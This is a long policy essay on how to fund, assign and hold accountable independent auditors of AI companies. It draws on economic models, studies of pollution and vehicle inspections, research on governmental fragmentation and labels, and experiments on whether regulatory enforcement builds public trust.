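Their model has 50 AI companies, 50 auditors and a government that requires every company to be audited. Each auditor decides whether to invest in good tools and staff. In the main example, investing costs 1 unit more than not investing and raises the auditor's chance of catching an unsafe company from zero to 60%. Companies can see whether their auditor has invested before they decide how safe to be. Ignoring safety gets a product to market sooner but risks a disaster, and in the case the researchers focus on, companies take care only if their auditor has invested.

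The government cannot tell which auditors have invested. It has 1.2 units to offer per company and can use one of three rules. Once companies have learned to adjust to their auditors, the auditors earn the following:

| Payment rule | Auditor who invests | Auditor who doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A flat fee for every audit | 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 | 1.2 |
| A bounty for each unsafe company caught | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
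| A fee that the auditor loses if it misses an unsafe company | 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 | 0 |

The flat fee pays auditors the same however thorough they are, so they save money by doing as little as possible. The bounty fails because good auditors scare companies into behaving safely, which leaves no unsafe companies to collect bounties on. Auditors then stop investing in good audits, and companies become careless again. Bounties could also tempt auditors to exaggerate or invent faults.

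Only the third rule, which the researchers call a "vigilant incentive", makes investment profitable. It funds the auditor as a deterrent, even when nothing goes wrong. The bonus in Gujarat similarly rewarded accurate readings, whether high or low.

The third rule works only if the government can discover what auditors missed, and *Both eyes open* accepts that the government must therefore be able to monitor AI companies itself. Rechecking a sample of audits would cost less than auditing every company, but it needs people with the same scarce skills. An auditor would also face no consequences for missing a fault while it stayed hidden, which could be years.

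The model also leaves out auditor shopping. It matches companies with auditors, and companies cannot reward a lenient auditor with more business. The researchers expect that in an open market, companies would pay more for auditors they believed would judge them favourably. If a government adopted the third rule but let companies choose their auditors, the rule's incentive could conflict with the auditors' incentive to be lenient.

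Reducing the number of auditors from 50 to about ten did not change the results, but reducing the number of AI companies to about ten weakened the benefits. Frontier AI has even fewer leading companies.

*Both eyes open* compares this market with a government that audits companies directly and always carefully. Direct auditing deterred all the unsafe behaviour that society would want to deter, while the market deterred only some of it. But the government also slowed companies down when the risks were worth taking, whereas private auditors gave up on companies they could not deter. The researchers count this as an advantage for the market, but it would be a weak one if the companies that ignored their auditors were building the most dangerous systems. The researchers acknowledge that overregulation is less of a concern when the harm to outsiders is large.

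### Proposals for independent AI auditors

Many of the 2026 proposals on AI auditing accept that auditors have a financial conflict of interest but disagree about how to remove it. *Frontier AI Auditing* comes from a group led by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit headed by Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief. The paper warns that banning fees that depend on the result, as Illinois does, is not enough, because an auditor may still fear that it will lose the next contract or its access to the next model if its report is unfavourable.

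The group wants auditors to disclose their financial ties and keep auditing separate from consulting. It also says lead auditors should not directly own shares in the company they audit, and people should wait before moving between an AI company and its auditor. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop for an auditor who accepts less access or weaker reporting duties.

*Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends that audit firms avoid depending heavily on any one client. Other fields often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, but the paper says frontier auditors would probably be unable to meet it. Even a firm that audited all six signatories of the White House Accord for equal fees, and did nothing else, would get 17% of its income from each. It would need other work to stay below either limit, and a firm with fewer clients would depend more on each.

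AVERI's group therefore wants to end direct payment by the audited company. It lists alternatives including payment by insurers, business customers, a regulator-run fund, or an industry levy. It doesn't recommend any of them yet because little evidence exists on how they perform, but in January it called for progress by the end of 2026. With less than a month left, companies still choose and pay their auditors under both the Accord and the Illinois act.

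A pooled fund is the closest of these to the Gujarat reform. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes one that AI companies would pay into. It says many assessors are small, which puts them at risk of depending financially on the companies whose products they evaluate. A fund would weaken that dependence only if companies couldn't influence who received the money. If each company could still pick its assessor and send the bill to the fund, lenient assessors would keep getting the work.

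AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money, so it has a reason to want an accurate audit. This is an advantage over an auditor who loses nothing when a client causes harm. But insurers also compete for customers, and they care about the losses they may have to cover. They would be less concerned with a disaster too large for any policy, or with unfair treatment that rarely leads to a successful lawsuit.

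AVERI has an interest in this debate. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026), its funders include the AI Underwriting Company and current and former employees of frontier AI companies. Some of the paper's contributors work for the insurer or for organisations that evaluate AI models. They would gain from a larger market for audits or insurance, though they may still be right about auditors' conflicts of interest.

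Other reformers want more competition. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* supports a "competitive marketplace" of licensed verifiers in which AI companies take part voluntarily. Connecticut has enacted a pilot scheme under which the state may approve up to five such organisations, and their certificates would help companies in court. According to AI Frontiers, developers would typically choose and pay the verifiers under such schemes. The legal benefit gives companies a reason to seek a certificate but not to prefer a demanding one, so licensing would have to ensure that verifiers are strict.

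Even independent auditors may look at the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important sources of risk and neglect the harms that affect people most. Such a system might also protect AI companies more than it protects the public. A randomly assigned auditor with secure funding could still spend its time on a checklist that left out biased decisions about jobs and loans.

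### How many, who chooses and who pays

How many auditors there are, who chooses them and who pays them are separate questions, though people often treat them as one when they argue about "independent auditors". The studies varied these features in different combinations.

| Evidence | Number of checkers | Who chose | Who paid | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duflo and colleagues, Gujarat | Not the subject of the test | Changed from the plant to random assignment | Changed from the plant to a central pool | More truthful reports and less pollution |
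| Becker and Milbourn, credit ratings | A third agency grew | The borrower throughout | The borrower throughout | Higher and less informative ratings |
| Bennett and colleagues, New York | More garages nearby | The driver throughout | The driver throughout | Slightly more passes |
| Barahona and colleagues, Chile | Another firm entered | The driver, once there was a choice | The driver throughout | Many more passes, especially when one firm became two |

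Of the possible causes of leniency, clients' power to choose their auditor has the strongest evidence. In Chile, drivers paid for inspections at prices set through public tenders both before and after a competitor arrived, but a driver who feared a strict inspection could go elsewhere only after it arrived. The New York results fit this explanation, since competition had the least effect for vehicles whose owners were unlikely or unable to switch.

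The effect of payment alone is harder to determine, because payment and selection changed together in Gujarat and the vehicle studies didn't vary who paid. The Chilean results suggest that client payment is less harmful when the client has no alternative. If so, AI companies could keep funding audits through a compulsory fee, as long as they couldn't decide who received it.

Adding auditors does the most harm when the client chooses among them. If a public body assigned three auditors to every frontier model, the number of auditors would not in itself help a company avoid a strict one. Most of the evidence in the table concerns clients having more checkers to choose from, so it isn't direct evidence against having several auditors check the same model. Credit ratings are a partial exception, since many bonds are rated by more than one agency. They suggest that checkers who review the same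 product can all become lenient if each depends on the same clients.

Preventing clients from choosing their auditors does not guarantee strict audits, so someone also has to recheck the auditors' work. American banks could not choose between state and federal examiners under the rotation that Agarwal and colleagues studied, yet the state examiners were still more lenient.

Barahona and colleagues propose either having one inspection firm per market or assigning drivers among several firms. Assignment among several firms suits AI better, because it would keep different auditing methods in use and leave a replacement if one auditor failed. A state agency could draw auditors at random from a register of qualified firms, exclude those with conflicts of interest, and pay them from a levy. If few firms qualified, a company might guess which one it would get, but it couldn't dismiss that firm for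 being strict.

### Whom the monitors should answer to

Ostrom's fourth principle is that monitors should be users of the resource or answer to them. If clean air is the resource, the factories in Gujarat were among its users. Under the old system the auditors answered to the factories, which led to false readings. Taken literally, the principle would support this arrangement, even though auditing improved when the experiment abolished it.

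A fisher suffers when neighbours overfish, but a factory owner loses little when the factory's smoke drifts over a city. When monitors answer to a group of people, it seems to matter more whether those people would suffer if the rules failed than whether they use the resource.

Chile's vehicle inspections provide a rough comparison, because each inspection covers both emissions and safety. After a competitor arrived, pass rates rose by about five percentage points on each part. Air pollution rose, but the researchers found no increase in accidents. One explanation they suggest is that drivers learned about their bad brakes even when the car passed, and then had them repaired or drove more carefully. Drivers have more reason to fix their brakes than their emissions, because other people breathe most of the exhaust. Accidents have many causes, so the study may have missed an effect, but the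 difference between pollution and accidents is what we would expect from Ostrom's reasoning.

Some of the harm from an AI company's failures falls on the company itself, through lawsuits, lost customers and damaged reputation. In those cases, an auditor who answers to the company may be useful to it. But when the harm falls mainly on rejected job applicants or the victims of a cyberattack, the auditor should answer to a body that represents them, and that body should control the auditor's appointment and fee.

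## Whether the public can tell who is responsible

AI auditors can answer to the people a failure would harm only if those people, or their representatives, know which auditor did what. That may become harder as more bodies share the work. David Lowery raised this objection to polycentric government in American cities, and it applies with little change to overlapping AI auditors.

In *Consumer sovereignty and quasi-market failure*, Lowery criticises "quasi-markets", in which public bodies compete for residents much as shops compete for customers. Boettke, Coyne and Leeson (2011) explain Lowery's argument about information in *Quasimarket failure*. Residents can put pressure on a local government by voting against it or moving away, but only if they know what it does. Where a county runs some services, a city others and special districts the rest, many residents cannot tell which body is responsible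 for a failure. Incompetent or corrupt officials can exploit this by blaming another body for their failures and taking credit for its successes. Residents may then punish or reward the wrong body.

AI auditors and regulators could also blame each other. Suppose hiring software passes a bias audit and is later found to reject older applicants unfairly. The auditor could say the official criteria didn't cover age, the regulator could say a competent auditor would have noticed anyway, and the employer could say both had approved the software. A rejected applicant would have no easy way to tell who was responsible.

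Delegation doesn't always reduce blame, though. In *Citizens Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure*, James, Jilke and colleagues (2016) told people different things about who ran a failing service. People blamed politicians less if a unit inside government ran it than if the politicians managed it themselves, but hiring a private firm didn't reduce the blame. A government that leaves AI checks to private auditors may therefore still be blamed for a failure, which gives it a reason to supervise them. But people in the experiment were told who was in charge, and Lowery argues that residents often don't know.

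### Lexington and Louisville

William Lyons and Lowery tested the argument in Kentucky in *Governmental Fragmentation versus Consolidation* (1989) by surveying residents of matched neighbourhoods in Lexington and in Jefferson County, which includes Louisville. Lexington had merged with its county in 1974, so one government ran most local services, while Jefferson County still contained many small cities. They asked residents what they knew about local services and taxes, whether they felt able to influence their government, whether they took part in local affairs and how satisfied they were.

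Lyons and Lowery found that residents of the small cities were no better informed, no more involved and no more satisfied than people in Lexington. If the polycentrists were right, these residents should have done better on all three. Boettke and colleagues report that residents of Jefferson County struggled to say whether their own city provided each of 11 basic services.

Two counties are a small sample, and matching cannot remove every difference between neighbourhoods. The satisfaction result is stronger evidence against the polycentrists' promise than it is of harm from fragmentation. If residents were confused about who provided their services but just as satisfied, the confusion may not have mattered much to them.

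Residents who are confused about which government provides a service may give the wrong body a good or bad rating. Lowery, Lyons and Dehoog (1990), in *Institutionally-induced attribution errors*, developed a way to separate people's ratings into a "true" part and a part that comes from crediting or blaming the wrong government. Suppose a resident rates each of a city's four services 4 out of 5, but wrongly thinks the city also runs a bus service, which they rate 1. The city's average rating falls from 4 to 3.4 because of buses it doesn't control. After a scandal at an AI company, the public could likewise give a low rating to an auditor that never checked that company.

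Louisville later merged with its surrounding county, after voters approved the plan by 54% to 46%. The Abell Foundation's *A 10-Year Perspective of the Merger of Louisville and Jefferson County, KY* describes mixed results after a decade, but also a bureaucracy that had become easier to navigate. This fits Lowery's argument, though it doesn't show whether residents could better tell who was responsible for what.

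Lowery also cites a survey of Long Island, New York, by Paul Teske, Mark Schneider, Michael Mintrom and Samuel Best. They asked homeowners whether their school district's spending was above, below or about the average for the 71 districts in their county. Only 20% answered correctly, even though residents could get this information in annual budget votes. Random guesses among the three answers would be right a third of the time, so many people must have said they didn't know or held a mistaken belief.

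A later poll on Long Island suggests a similar difficulty in telling who is responsible. When the Long Island Index (2007) asked who should be responsible for cutting property taxes, 36% named the county executives, 27% named state officials and 7% named the local school boards, although school budgets made up 65% of the property tax burden. Some people may have known this and wanted the state to pay more.

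### Direct experience and the informed few

One reply from polycentrists is that these surveys asked about the wrong things. Boettke and colleagues quote Michael McGinnis's point that earlier studies, such as the Indianapolis police ratings, concerned a single service, while Lyons and Lowery covered many. Residents have first-hand experience of the police, even if they don't know who maintains the sewers.

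Holbrook and Weinschenk's *Information, Political Bias, and Public Perceptions of Local Conditions in U.S. Cities* found that people's views of the local economy, schools and crime reflected actual conditions, but the connection was strongest among those with more education and knowledge. It used two surveys, one of more than 6,000 people in 39 cities and another of more than 47,000 in 26.

This reply mostly fails for AI. People can tell when a chatbot gives them a useless answer, but a job applicant rejected by software sees only the rejection, which looks the same whether or not the software is fair. Nobody can learn from daily life whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

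Another reply is that most people don't need to know much. *Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory* (1992), an early paper from the Long Island project, argues that a minority of well-informed customers keeps a market competitive for everyone. A shopkeeper who raises prices loses the customers who compare prices, so those who never compare also pay less. The paper uses a survey of more than 500 households to argue that an informed group of residents can do the same for local government. The researchers thought people who had recently moved were especially likely to belong to this group, since they had just had to choose where to live.

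*The Empirical Evidence for Citizen Information and a Local Market for Public Goods* (Lowery, Lyons and colleagues, 1995) is an exchange between Teske and his colleagues and their critics. The critics objected that education was an unusual service and that even the better-informed residents didn't know enough to create a competitive market. Teske and his colleagues defended their measures and pointed out how important schools are in local politics.

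This reply is more likely to hold for AI, because journalists, insurers, researchers and large customers can read audits that most people never will. But it works only if these informed few want the same things as everyone else. An employer buying hiring software may study its audits closely but care mainly about avoiding lawsuits. The reply also fails if companies can give informed people a better product. Transluce found that an AI model can respond differently to different users, whereas a town cannot easily repair the roads only for residents who read the budget.

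### Labels with uncertain standards

People without time to study audits might rely on a shortcut. Boettke and colleagues mention the economist Donald Wittman's view that voters can use a politician's party as one. For AI, the shortcut could be a label showing that a system had passed an audit. Several auditors could each issue their own label, and their standards might differ.

In *Label Confusion* (2011), Rick Harbaugh, John Maxwell and Béatrice Roussillon use a model to show that labels become less informative when people are unsure what standard a label stands for, and that adding more labels makes this worse. People also start to doubt a label when a product with a poor reputation earns it. They call this the "Groucho effect", after Groucho Marx's joke about not wanting to join any club that would have him as a member.

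In a simplified example, products range evenly in quality from 0 to 100, and every product that meets a label's standard carries the label. If everyone knows that the standard is 70, labelled products average 85 and the rest average 35, a gap of 50 points. If everyone knows that it is 20, the averages are 60 and 10, and the gap is still 50.

Now suppose people think the standard is equally likely to be 20 or 70. A lenient label appears on 80% of products and a strict one on only 30%, so the sight of a label makes it more likely that the standard is lenient. The probability of leniency rises from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3) = 73%. People should then expect a labelled product to have a quality of

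0.73 × 60 + 0.27 × 85 ≈ 67.

The same reasoning gives 29 for a product without a label, so the gap shrinks from 50 points to about 37.

More labels reduce the reward for meeting a strict standard. Suppose each label's standard is independently 20 or 70, a company needs only one label, and people cannot tell the labels apart. The expected quality of a labelled product falls to 63 with two labels and to 60 with five, because at least one of five is almost certainly lenient. A company that passes the strictest audit then gets no more credit than people would give it for passing the most lenient one.

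British supermarkets once used several label formats to show how much fat, salt and sugar their products contained. *Comprehension and Use of UK Nutrition Signpost Labelling Schemes* (2009), a study by Sally Malam and colleagues for the Food Standards Agency, found that shoppers had trouble comparing products whose labels used different formats. The government introduced a single voluntary format in 2013. The earlier labels at least covered the same nutrients, whereas AI auditors may disagree about what to measure.

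The European Commission has counted 230 sustainability labels in the European Union and estimates that about half of green labels have weak or no verification. A 2024 EU directive bans sustainability labels unless they come from a public authority or are based on a certification scheme that meets certain conditions. Member states were due to apply it from September 2026. The directive still allows several labels to compete, but it is meant to remove those that nobody has properly checked. Knowles and Richards make the same distinction between genuine audits and self-certification.

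### Marks and names in AI

In an early study of labels for AI, *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Nicolas Scharowski, Michaela Benk and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others. A certification label increased people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. Interviewees said a label could ease worries about privacy but was less able to settle doubts about a model's performance.

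The study shows that people respond to a label, but not that they can tell a good label from a bad one. If any plausible label raises trust, a careless auditor can benefit as much as a careful one, at least until a scandal. The study's participants also considered whether to use AI systems, a choice that many people subject to AI do not have.

Existing certificates and marks are easy to misread. A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, covers how a company organises its work on AI, so a certified company could still sell an unsafe model. In Europe, high-risk AI systems will carry the CE mark, which already appears on toys and electrical goods. The mark will look the same whether the system was assessed by its developer or by an outside assessor called a notified body, except that a notified body's identification number will follow it. Few people are likely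 to know that the number indicates an outside check.

Public recognition of auditors' names may matter as much as recognition of their certification marks. AI auditors would probably be as obscure as Britain's Meat Hygiene Service was, because most of their work happens inside companies. Polls that ask whether people trust the government to regulate AI don't show whether they know who is responsible, since people can answer without being able to name a regulator.

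Researchers could adapt Lyons and Lowery's method by describing ten uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or reading medical scans, and asking people who checks each one and who can punish a breach. In Kentucky, some government was responsible for every service on their list. For many uses of AI in the United States today, the correct answer would be that no outside check is required. People who assumed that some agency was checking these uses would have misplaced trust, and adding more auditors of frontier models wouldn't correct their mistake.

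### When the checkers disagree

Even people who can name the auditors may not know how to interpret a public dispute between them. An auditor who contradicts another has shown some independence, but the dispute may also suggest that nobody knows how to audit AI.

Disputes between auditors should be taken seriously because they make a serious fault more likely. In the earlier example, three independent auditors who each had a 60% chance of finding a serious fault disagreed about 72% of faulty models. If each also reports a fault in 10% of sound models, they will disagree about 27% of those. Suppose one model in five has a serious fault. Three clean reports reduce the probability of a fault from 20% to about 2%, while a split verdict raises it to 40%. The model is still more likely to be sound than faulty, so the right response to a split verdict is to investigate further.

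In *Alarmist Decisions with Divergent Risk Information* (1997), the economist W. Kip Viscusi found that people who received conflicting estimates of a risk gave too much weight to the highest one. If three auditors reported on an AI system, people might treat one bad report as proof of danger. This could be reasonable when a catastrophe is possible, but it would also let one careless auditor frighten people away from a safe medical tool.

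Disagreement can damage the experts' reputation too. Michael Smithson's experiments in *Conflict Aversion* (1999) found that most people preferred sources who agreed on something vague to sources who disagreed but were precise, and thought the disagreeing sources less credible. Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice reviewed later research in *A Review of the Effects of Uncertainty in Public Science Communication* (2020) and found that disagreement among scientists tended to have negative effects on audiences, while technical uncertainty, such as a margin of error, usually had positive effects or none.

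These findings give auditors a reason to hide their differences behind a vague joint statement. Doing so would make the auditors look more credible, but the public would lose the information that makes having several of them worthwhile.

How people explain a dispute between experts seems to depend on their education and how much they think they know about the topic. In *Public Perceptions of Expert Disagreement* (2017), Nathan Dieckmann, Branden Johnson and colleagues asked Americans why experts might disagree about 56 forecasts. People who had less education or said they knew little about a topic were most likely to blame incompetence. Those who said they knew more tended to suspect financial or ideological bias. The most educated were more inclined to think the subject was complex or unpredictable. AI auditors should therefore not expect the public to see a dispute between them as proof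 of their independence. If companies pay the auditors, people who suspect financial bias may be right.

Two official bodies examined different evidence on the weedkiller glyphosate and reached different conclusions. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans. That November the European Food Safety Authority concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer. The cancer agency used published studies, including studies of commercial weedkillers, while the food authority concentrated on glyphosate itself and also used companies' unpublished studies.

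More than a million Europeans signed a petition to ban glyphosate and to stop regulators from relying on industry studies. The EU kept glyphosate on the market but passed a law requiring its food authority to publish more of the studies it used. The dispute over glyphosate's safety was probably not the only reason people signed, since many of them may have opposed pesticides anyway. But the dispute drew attention to how a regulator had reached its verdict, and a single unchallenged opinion might not have.

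### One register, one format or one verdict

A public register could solve much of Lowery's problem. For each AI system or company, it would list who had checked what and when, who had paid, and who could punish a breach. California's planned register of AI auditors would list who may do certain audits, but not which systems each auditor had examined. A fuller register would help journalists and lawyers more than the general public, who would rarely look at it, but it would still be useful if a few informed people can act on everyone else's behalf.

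A common format would let people compare audit results. For example, local councils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland inspect restaurants separately but use the same hygiene rating from 0 to 5, which many restaurants display on the door. Customers don't need to know which council did the inspection. However, only one council inspects each restaurant, so the scheme doesn't have to resolve disagreements between inspectors. A single score would also suit AI less well, because a model can be good at protecting privacy and bad at resisting misuse.

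A body that combined the auditors' findings into one verdict would give the public the simplest message and one organisation to praise or blame. But a majority vote could hide a fault that only one auditor had found, and whoever controlled the body could suppress an unwelcome report. The unexplained fall in the deficiencies published by the PCAOB shows how little outsiders can do when they see only the final result.

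A combined verdict is much safer if the register also contains the separate reports in a common format. The body that announces the verdict could then be required to explain any disagreement, including whether the auditors tested different things. For a hiring tool, it might announce that two of three auditors passed the tool, that the third found it unfairly rejected older applicants, and that a named regulator would decide by a given date whether employers could keep using it.

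## Whether seeing rules enforced makes people trust

A clear public verdict on an AI system helps only if people's trust responds to it. Knowles and Richards expect people to trust AI more once they see someone enforce the rules. Researchers have tested similar claims with regulators of food, banks, schools and hospitals. Most citizens never deal with these regulators directly, as van Erp notes in *Citizen perceptions of regulatory enforcement styles*, and the same is true of AI auditors.

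### Fines and warnings in six countries

*Does enforcement style influence citizen trust in regulatory agencies?* (Grimmelikhuijsen, Aleksovska and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the largest experiments, a 2021 survey of 5,765 people in Belgium, Denmark, Germany, Israel, the Netherlands and Norway. The experiment was part of TiGRE, a European research project on trust in governance and regulation.

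Every participant read three invented cases, in which a vegetable grower used too much of a toxic pesticide, a bank failed to notice money laundering, and a hospital stored patients' data on an insecure server that hackers broke into. Most participants then read how their country's regulator had responded. The researchers randomly varied whether the regulator interpreted the rules strictly, imposed a high fine or only a formal warning, and heard the offender's side first. A control group read about the violation and the regulator's general duties, but not about its response. Participants then rated the regulator's competence, honesty and concern for the public interest from 1 to 7.

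| Comparison | Difference in trust in the regulator |
|---|---|
| News of enforcement instead of none | +0.05 (could be chance) |
| High fine instead of a warning | +0.14 |
| Strict interpretation instead of a flexible one | +0.13 |
| Hearing the offender's side instead of not | +0.03 (could be chance) |
| Living in the Netherlands instead of Israel | +0.88 |

A difference of 0.14 points is about a tenth of a standard deviation. A person who had read about a fine would have higher trust than a person who had read about a warning about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the fine made no difference. Fines had the smallest effect in data protection (0.07 points), the closest of the three fields to AI. In Norway, news of enforcement reduced trust in the data protection regulator.

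These results count against the idea that a few well-publicised penalties would transform public trust in AI. They don't refute Knowles and Richards, though, because nobody in the experiment read that a regulator had done nothing. The control group may have assumed that the regulator would act, so ignoring violations could still destroy trust even if punishing them adds little.

Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues also suggest that trust in some countries may already have been so high that it had little room to rise. The effects were strongest in Israel, where trust was lowest. If trust in AI regulation starts low, enforcement might affect it more than it affected trust in Dutch food inspectors. People may also form their opinion of a regulator over years, in which case a single story about a fine is a weak test of whether enforcement builds trust.

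For AI, it matters more whether enforcement makes people trust the companies being regulated. Aleksovska, Grimmelikhuijsen and van Erp (2022) tested this in *Effects of regulatory instruments and enforcement styles on citizen trust*, using the same experiment. News of enforcement significantly raised trust in the companies in two of 18 comparisons, which covered three fields in each of six countries, and a fine raised it more than a warning in only one. At the usual significance threshold, we would expect about one false positive in 18 tests. The results mostly leaned in the expected direction, so there may be a real effect, but it must be small.

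### Publishing what a regulator decides

Another experiment tested whether seeing how regulators make decisions increases people's trust in them. In *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?*, Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues surveyed 1,546 Dutch adults about the regulators of schools, health care and financial markets. Control groups read only a general description of one regulator. The other groups also read that it had discovered a violation, given the offender a year to improve, and then imposed a sanction. Some of these groups also read how the regulator had reached this decision, why, or both.

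People who read about the decision trusted the regulator more. The effect was small and was not significant for the financial regulator. The type of information accounted for about 2% of the variation in trust. Adding an explanation made little difference overall, although it did raise trust in the schools inspectorate.

The control groups in the Dutch study, unlike those in TiGRE, read about no wrongdoing. Publicity therefore raised trust in two of the regulators even though it revealed that someone had broken the rules. Three of the study's six authors worked for the regulators it tested, but the researchers assigned participants at random, which limits how much those authors' loyalties could have affected the result.

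It is harder to tell whether the openness or the punishment reassured people, since everyone who read about the decision also read that the offender was eventually punished. People generally agreed more with the sanction than with the second chance, except in the case of schools, perhaps because the fine would have left less money for teaching. TiGRE separates the two better because it changed only the response to the same violation, and there a harsher punishment added 0.14 points. Publishing decisions and punishing offenders may each earn a regulator a little trust.

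Before the Dutch experiment began, 63% of participants agreed that they trusted the financial regulator to do its job well, but only 28% said they had a reasonably good idea of what it did. At least a third of participants must therefore have trusted it without knowing much about its work. This looks like Giddens's tacit acceptance. It shows that a regulator can have public trust even when people don't see it working, but not whether it deserves that trust.

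Regulators also publish information about the companies they oversee. In *Regulators as guardians of trust?*, Grimmelikhuijsen, de Vries and Bouwman (2024) tested 12 ways of presenting such information about consumer rights, health care safety and nuclear plant safety to 5,303 people in the Netherlands. The information generally increased trust in the regulated industries slightly, but the effect depended on the field and the presentation. This is the most encouraging evidence that visible oversight can build trust, because it concerns trust in the industries themselves.

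Merely having the right to see information doesn't seem to reassure people. *Latent transparency and trust in government* (Grimmelikhuijsen, Piotrowski and Van Ryzin) describes two experiments on people's awareness of American freedom-of-information law. Awareness had either no relation or a slightly negative relation to trust in government agencies. A public register of AI audits might likewise do little to raise trust among people who know it exists but never open it.

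### When publicity reveals how much went wrong

People who hear that a company was punished learn both that it broke the rules and that someone caught it. Suppose a person believes that 10% of AI companies break a safety rule and that the regulator catches half of them, so 5% of companies break the rule without being caught. After a series of fines, the person concludes that 30% break the rule and that the regulator catches 80% of those. The person now thinks the regulator is much more effective, but also that 6% of companies break the rule without being caught, up from 5%. News of punishments can therefore raise trust in the regulator while lowering trust in the industry.

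A regulator's successes are also less visible than its failures. Nobody sees the accident that an inspection prevented, but a scandal makes people ask why the regulator missed it. Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues add that news coverage of regulators tends to be negative, and that most people know regulators only through the news.

Grimmelikhuijsen, de Vries and Zijlstra (2018), in *Breaking bad news without breaking trust*, studied a Dutch regulator that had to announce its own mistake. They surveyed people five days before the press release and ran an experiment two days after it. The press release, which apologised and concentrated on improvements, did not necessarily reduce readers' trust. Newspaper articles concentrated on what had gone wrong and lowered people's opinion of the regulator's competence, but not of its honesty or good intentions. The researchers warn against overstating the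 size of even this effect.

Staying silent tends to be worse than responding to criticism. In *Damage control*, Aleksovska, Salomonsen and colleagues (2025) asked 1,568 Danes to react to reports that a regulator had been too lenient or too strict. The regulator either stayed silent, made an excuse, justified itself, apologised, or promised to put things right. The effects varied between fields, but justifications and plans for remedial action did best overall. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, admitting responsibility did not seem to be the key to trust.

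These studies suggest that an AI auditor that missed a fault could admit it without losing all public trust, particularly if it explained what it would change. But a justification that restores trust may still be a bad one. The experiments measured how well regulators' statements restored trust, and participants, who read a short text, could not check whether the promised improvements would happen.

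### Whether people care who enforces

The experiments so far involved a public regulator, but two others, with 1,195 participants in total, compared public regulation with its alternatives. In *Varieties of regulatory regimes and their effect on citizens’ trust in firms*, Maman, Feldman and Levi-Faur (2023) asked how willing people would be to trust a financial technology firm under different arrangements. Trust in the firm fell when something else replaced traditional state regulation. An earlier version, *Varieties of Regulatory Regimes and their Effect on Public Trust*, compared nine arrangements and found that trust rose when a state regulator existed and fell under self-regulation or deregulation.

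The exception was people who already trusted the regulator. They trusted the firm more even when the regulator relied on the firm's pledges. The White House Accord also relies on pledges, but it has no regulator behind it, so its signatories can't rely on this exception. They would probably gain more public trust from enforcement by a public regulator than from more pledges.

The finding favours having a public authority in the system, but it doesn't show that the authority should work alone. In *Trust and regulation*, Verhoest, Redert and colleagues list the choice between a single centre and a polycentric arrangement among the features of regulation that may affect trust. None of the experiments above varied this feature. Every participant judged one regulator at a time, so we can't tell how they would have reacted if a second regulator had confirmed or contradicted the first.

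### What people say about AI

Polls show strong public support for regulating AI. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. It found that 70% thought AI needed regulation, while 43% considered existing laws adequate. Most respondents (83%) said safeguards such as human oversight and independent checks would make them more willing to trust an AI system. KPMG sells such checks, but the result agrees with other polls.

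In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute asked a similar question in *How do people feel about AI?* (2025). They found that 72% of people said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier, and 88% thought it important that the government or regulators can stop the use of a harmful AI product. Support for such enforcement powers was stronger than for reports alone.

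However, people may not be good at predicting what would reassure them. Most say that regulation would increase their trust, but trust barely changed among TiGRE's participants when they read about regulators doing their job. A first law could have a much larger effect than another fine under an existing one. Still, the 72% figure is not a reliable estimate of how many people an AI law would reassure.

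People can also want regulation without trusting those who would carry it out. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the Pew Research Center, found that 62% of American adults had little or no confidence in their government to regulate AI effectively. More worried that regulation would not go far enough (58%) than that it would go too far (21%).

Small changes in a question's wording can affect the answers. In *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), Pew asked whether people trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, and 47% of Americans said they didn't, compared with the 62% who had lacked confidence in the government. The president changed between the two surveys, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. Across 25 countries, a median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI and 53% trusted the European Union, but only 37%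 trusted the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based.

Gallup asked Americans in 2025 who should test AI systems for safety, and 72% favoured independent experts. The phrase "independent experts" is attractive and doesn't specify who pays them, so the figure might be much lower for outside auditors chosen and hired by an AI company.

None of these questions asked people to choose between one regulator and several independent bodies. People who want independent experts might be equally happy with a single public institute that employs them. The polls therefore don't settle the debate, though both sides can quote them.

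### A game of trust and enforcement

Trust and enforcement may depend on each other. *Trust AI Regulation?*, by Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), models this as a game between users, developers and regulators. Users decide whether to trust an AI system enough to use it, developers decide whether to follow the safety rules, and regulators decide whether to enforce them. The model uses evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whoever is doing better, so they don't have to be perfectly rational or well informed.

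The following payoffs, based on numbers from the paper, apply when users trust the system. Safety lowers a developer's payoff by 0.5, and getting caught breaking the rules lowers it by 1.5. Enforcement lowers a regulator's payoff by 0.5, and punishing someone lowers it by another 0.5. ε is the value of unsafe AI compared with safe AI. It is positive if unsafe AI is still worth using and negative if it does more harm than good.

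| Developer | Regulator | User gets | Developer gets | Regulator gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe | Doesn't enforce | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Unsafe | Enforces | 4ε | 2.5 | 3 |
| Unsafe | Doesn't enforce | 4ε | 4 | 4 |

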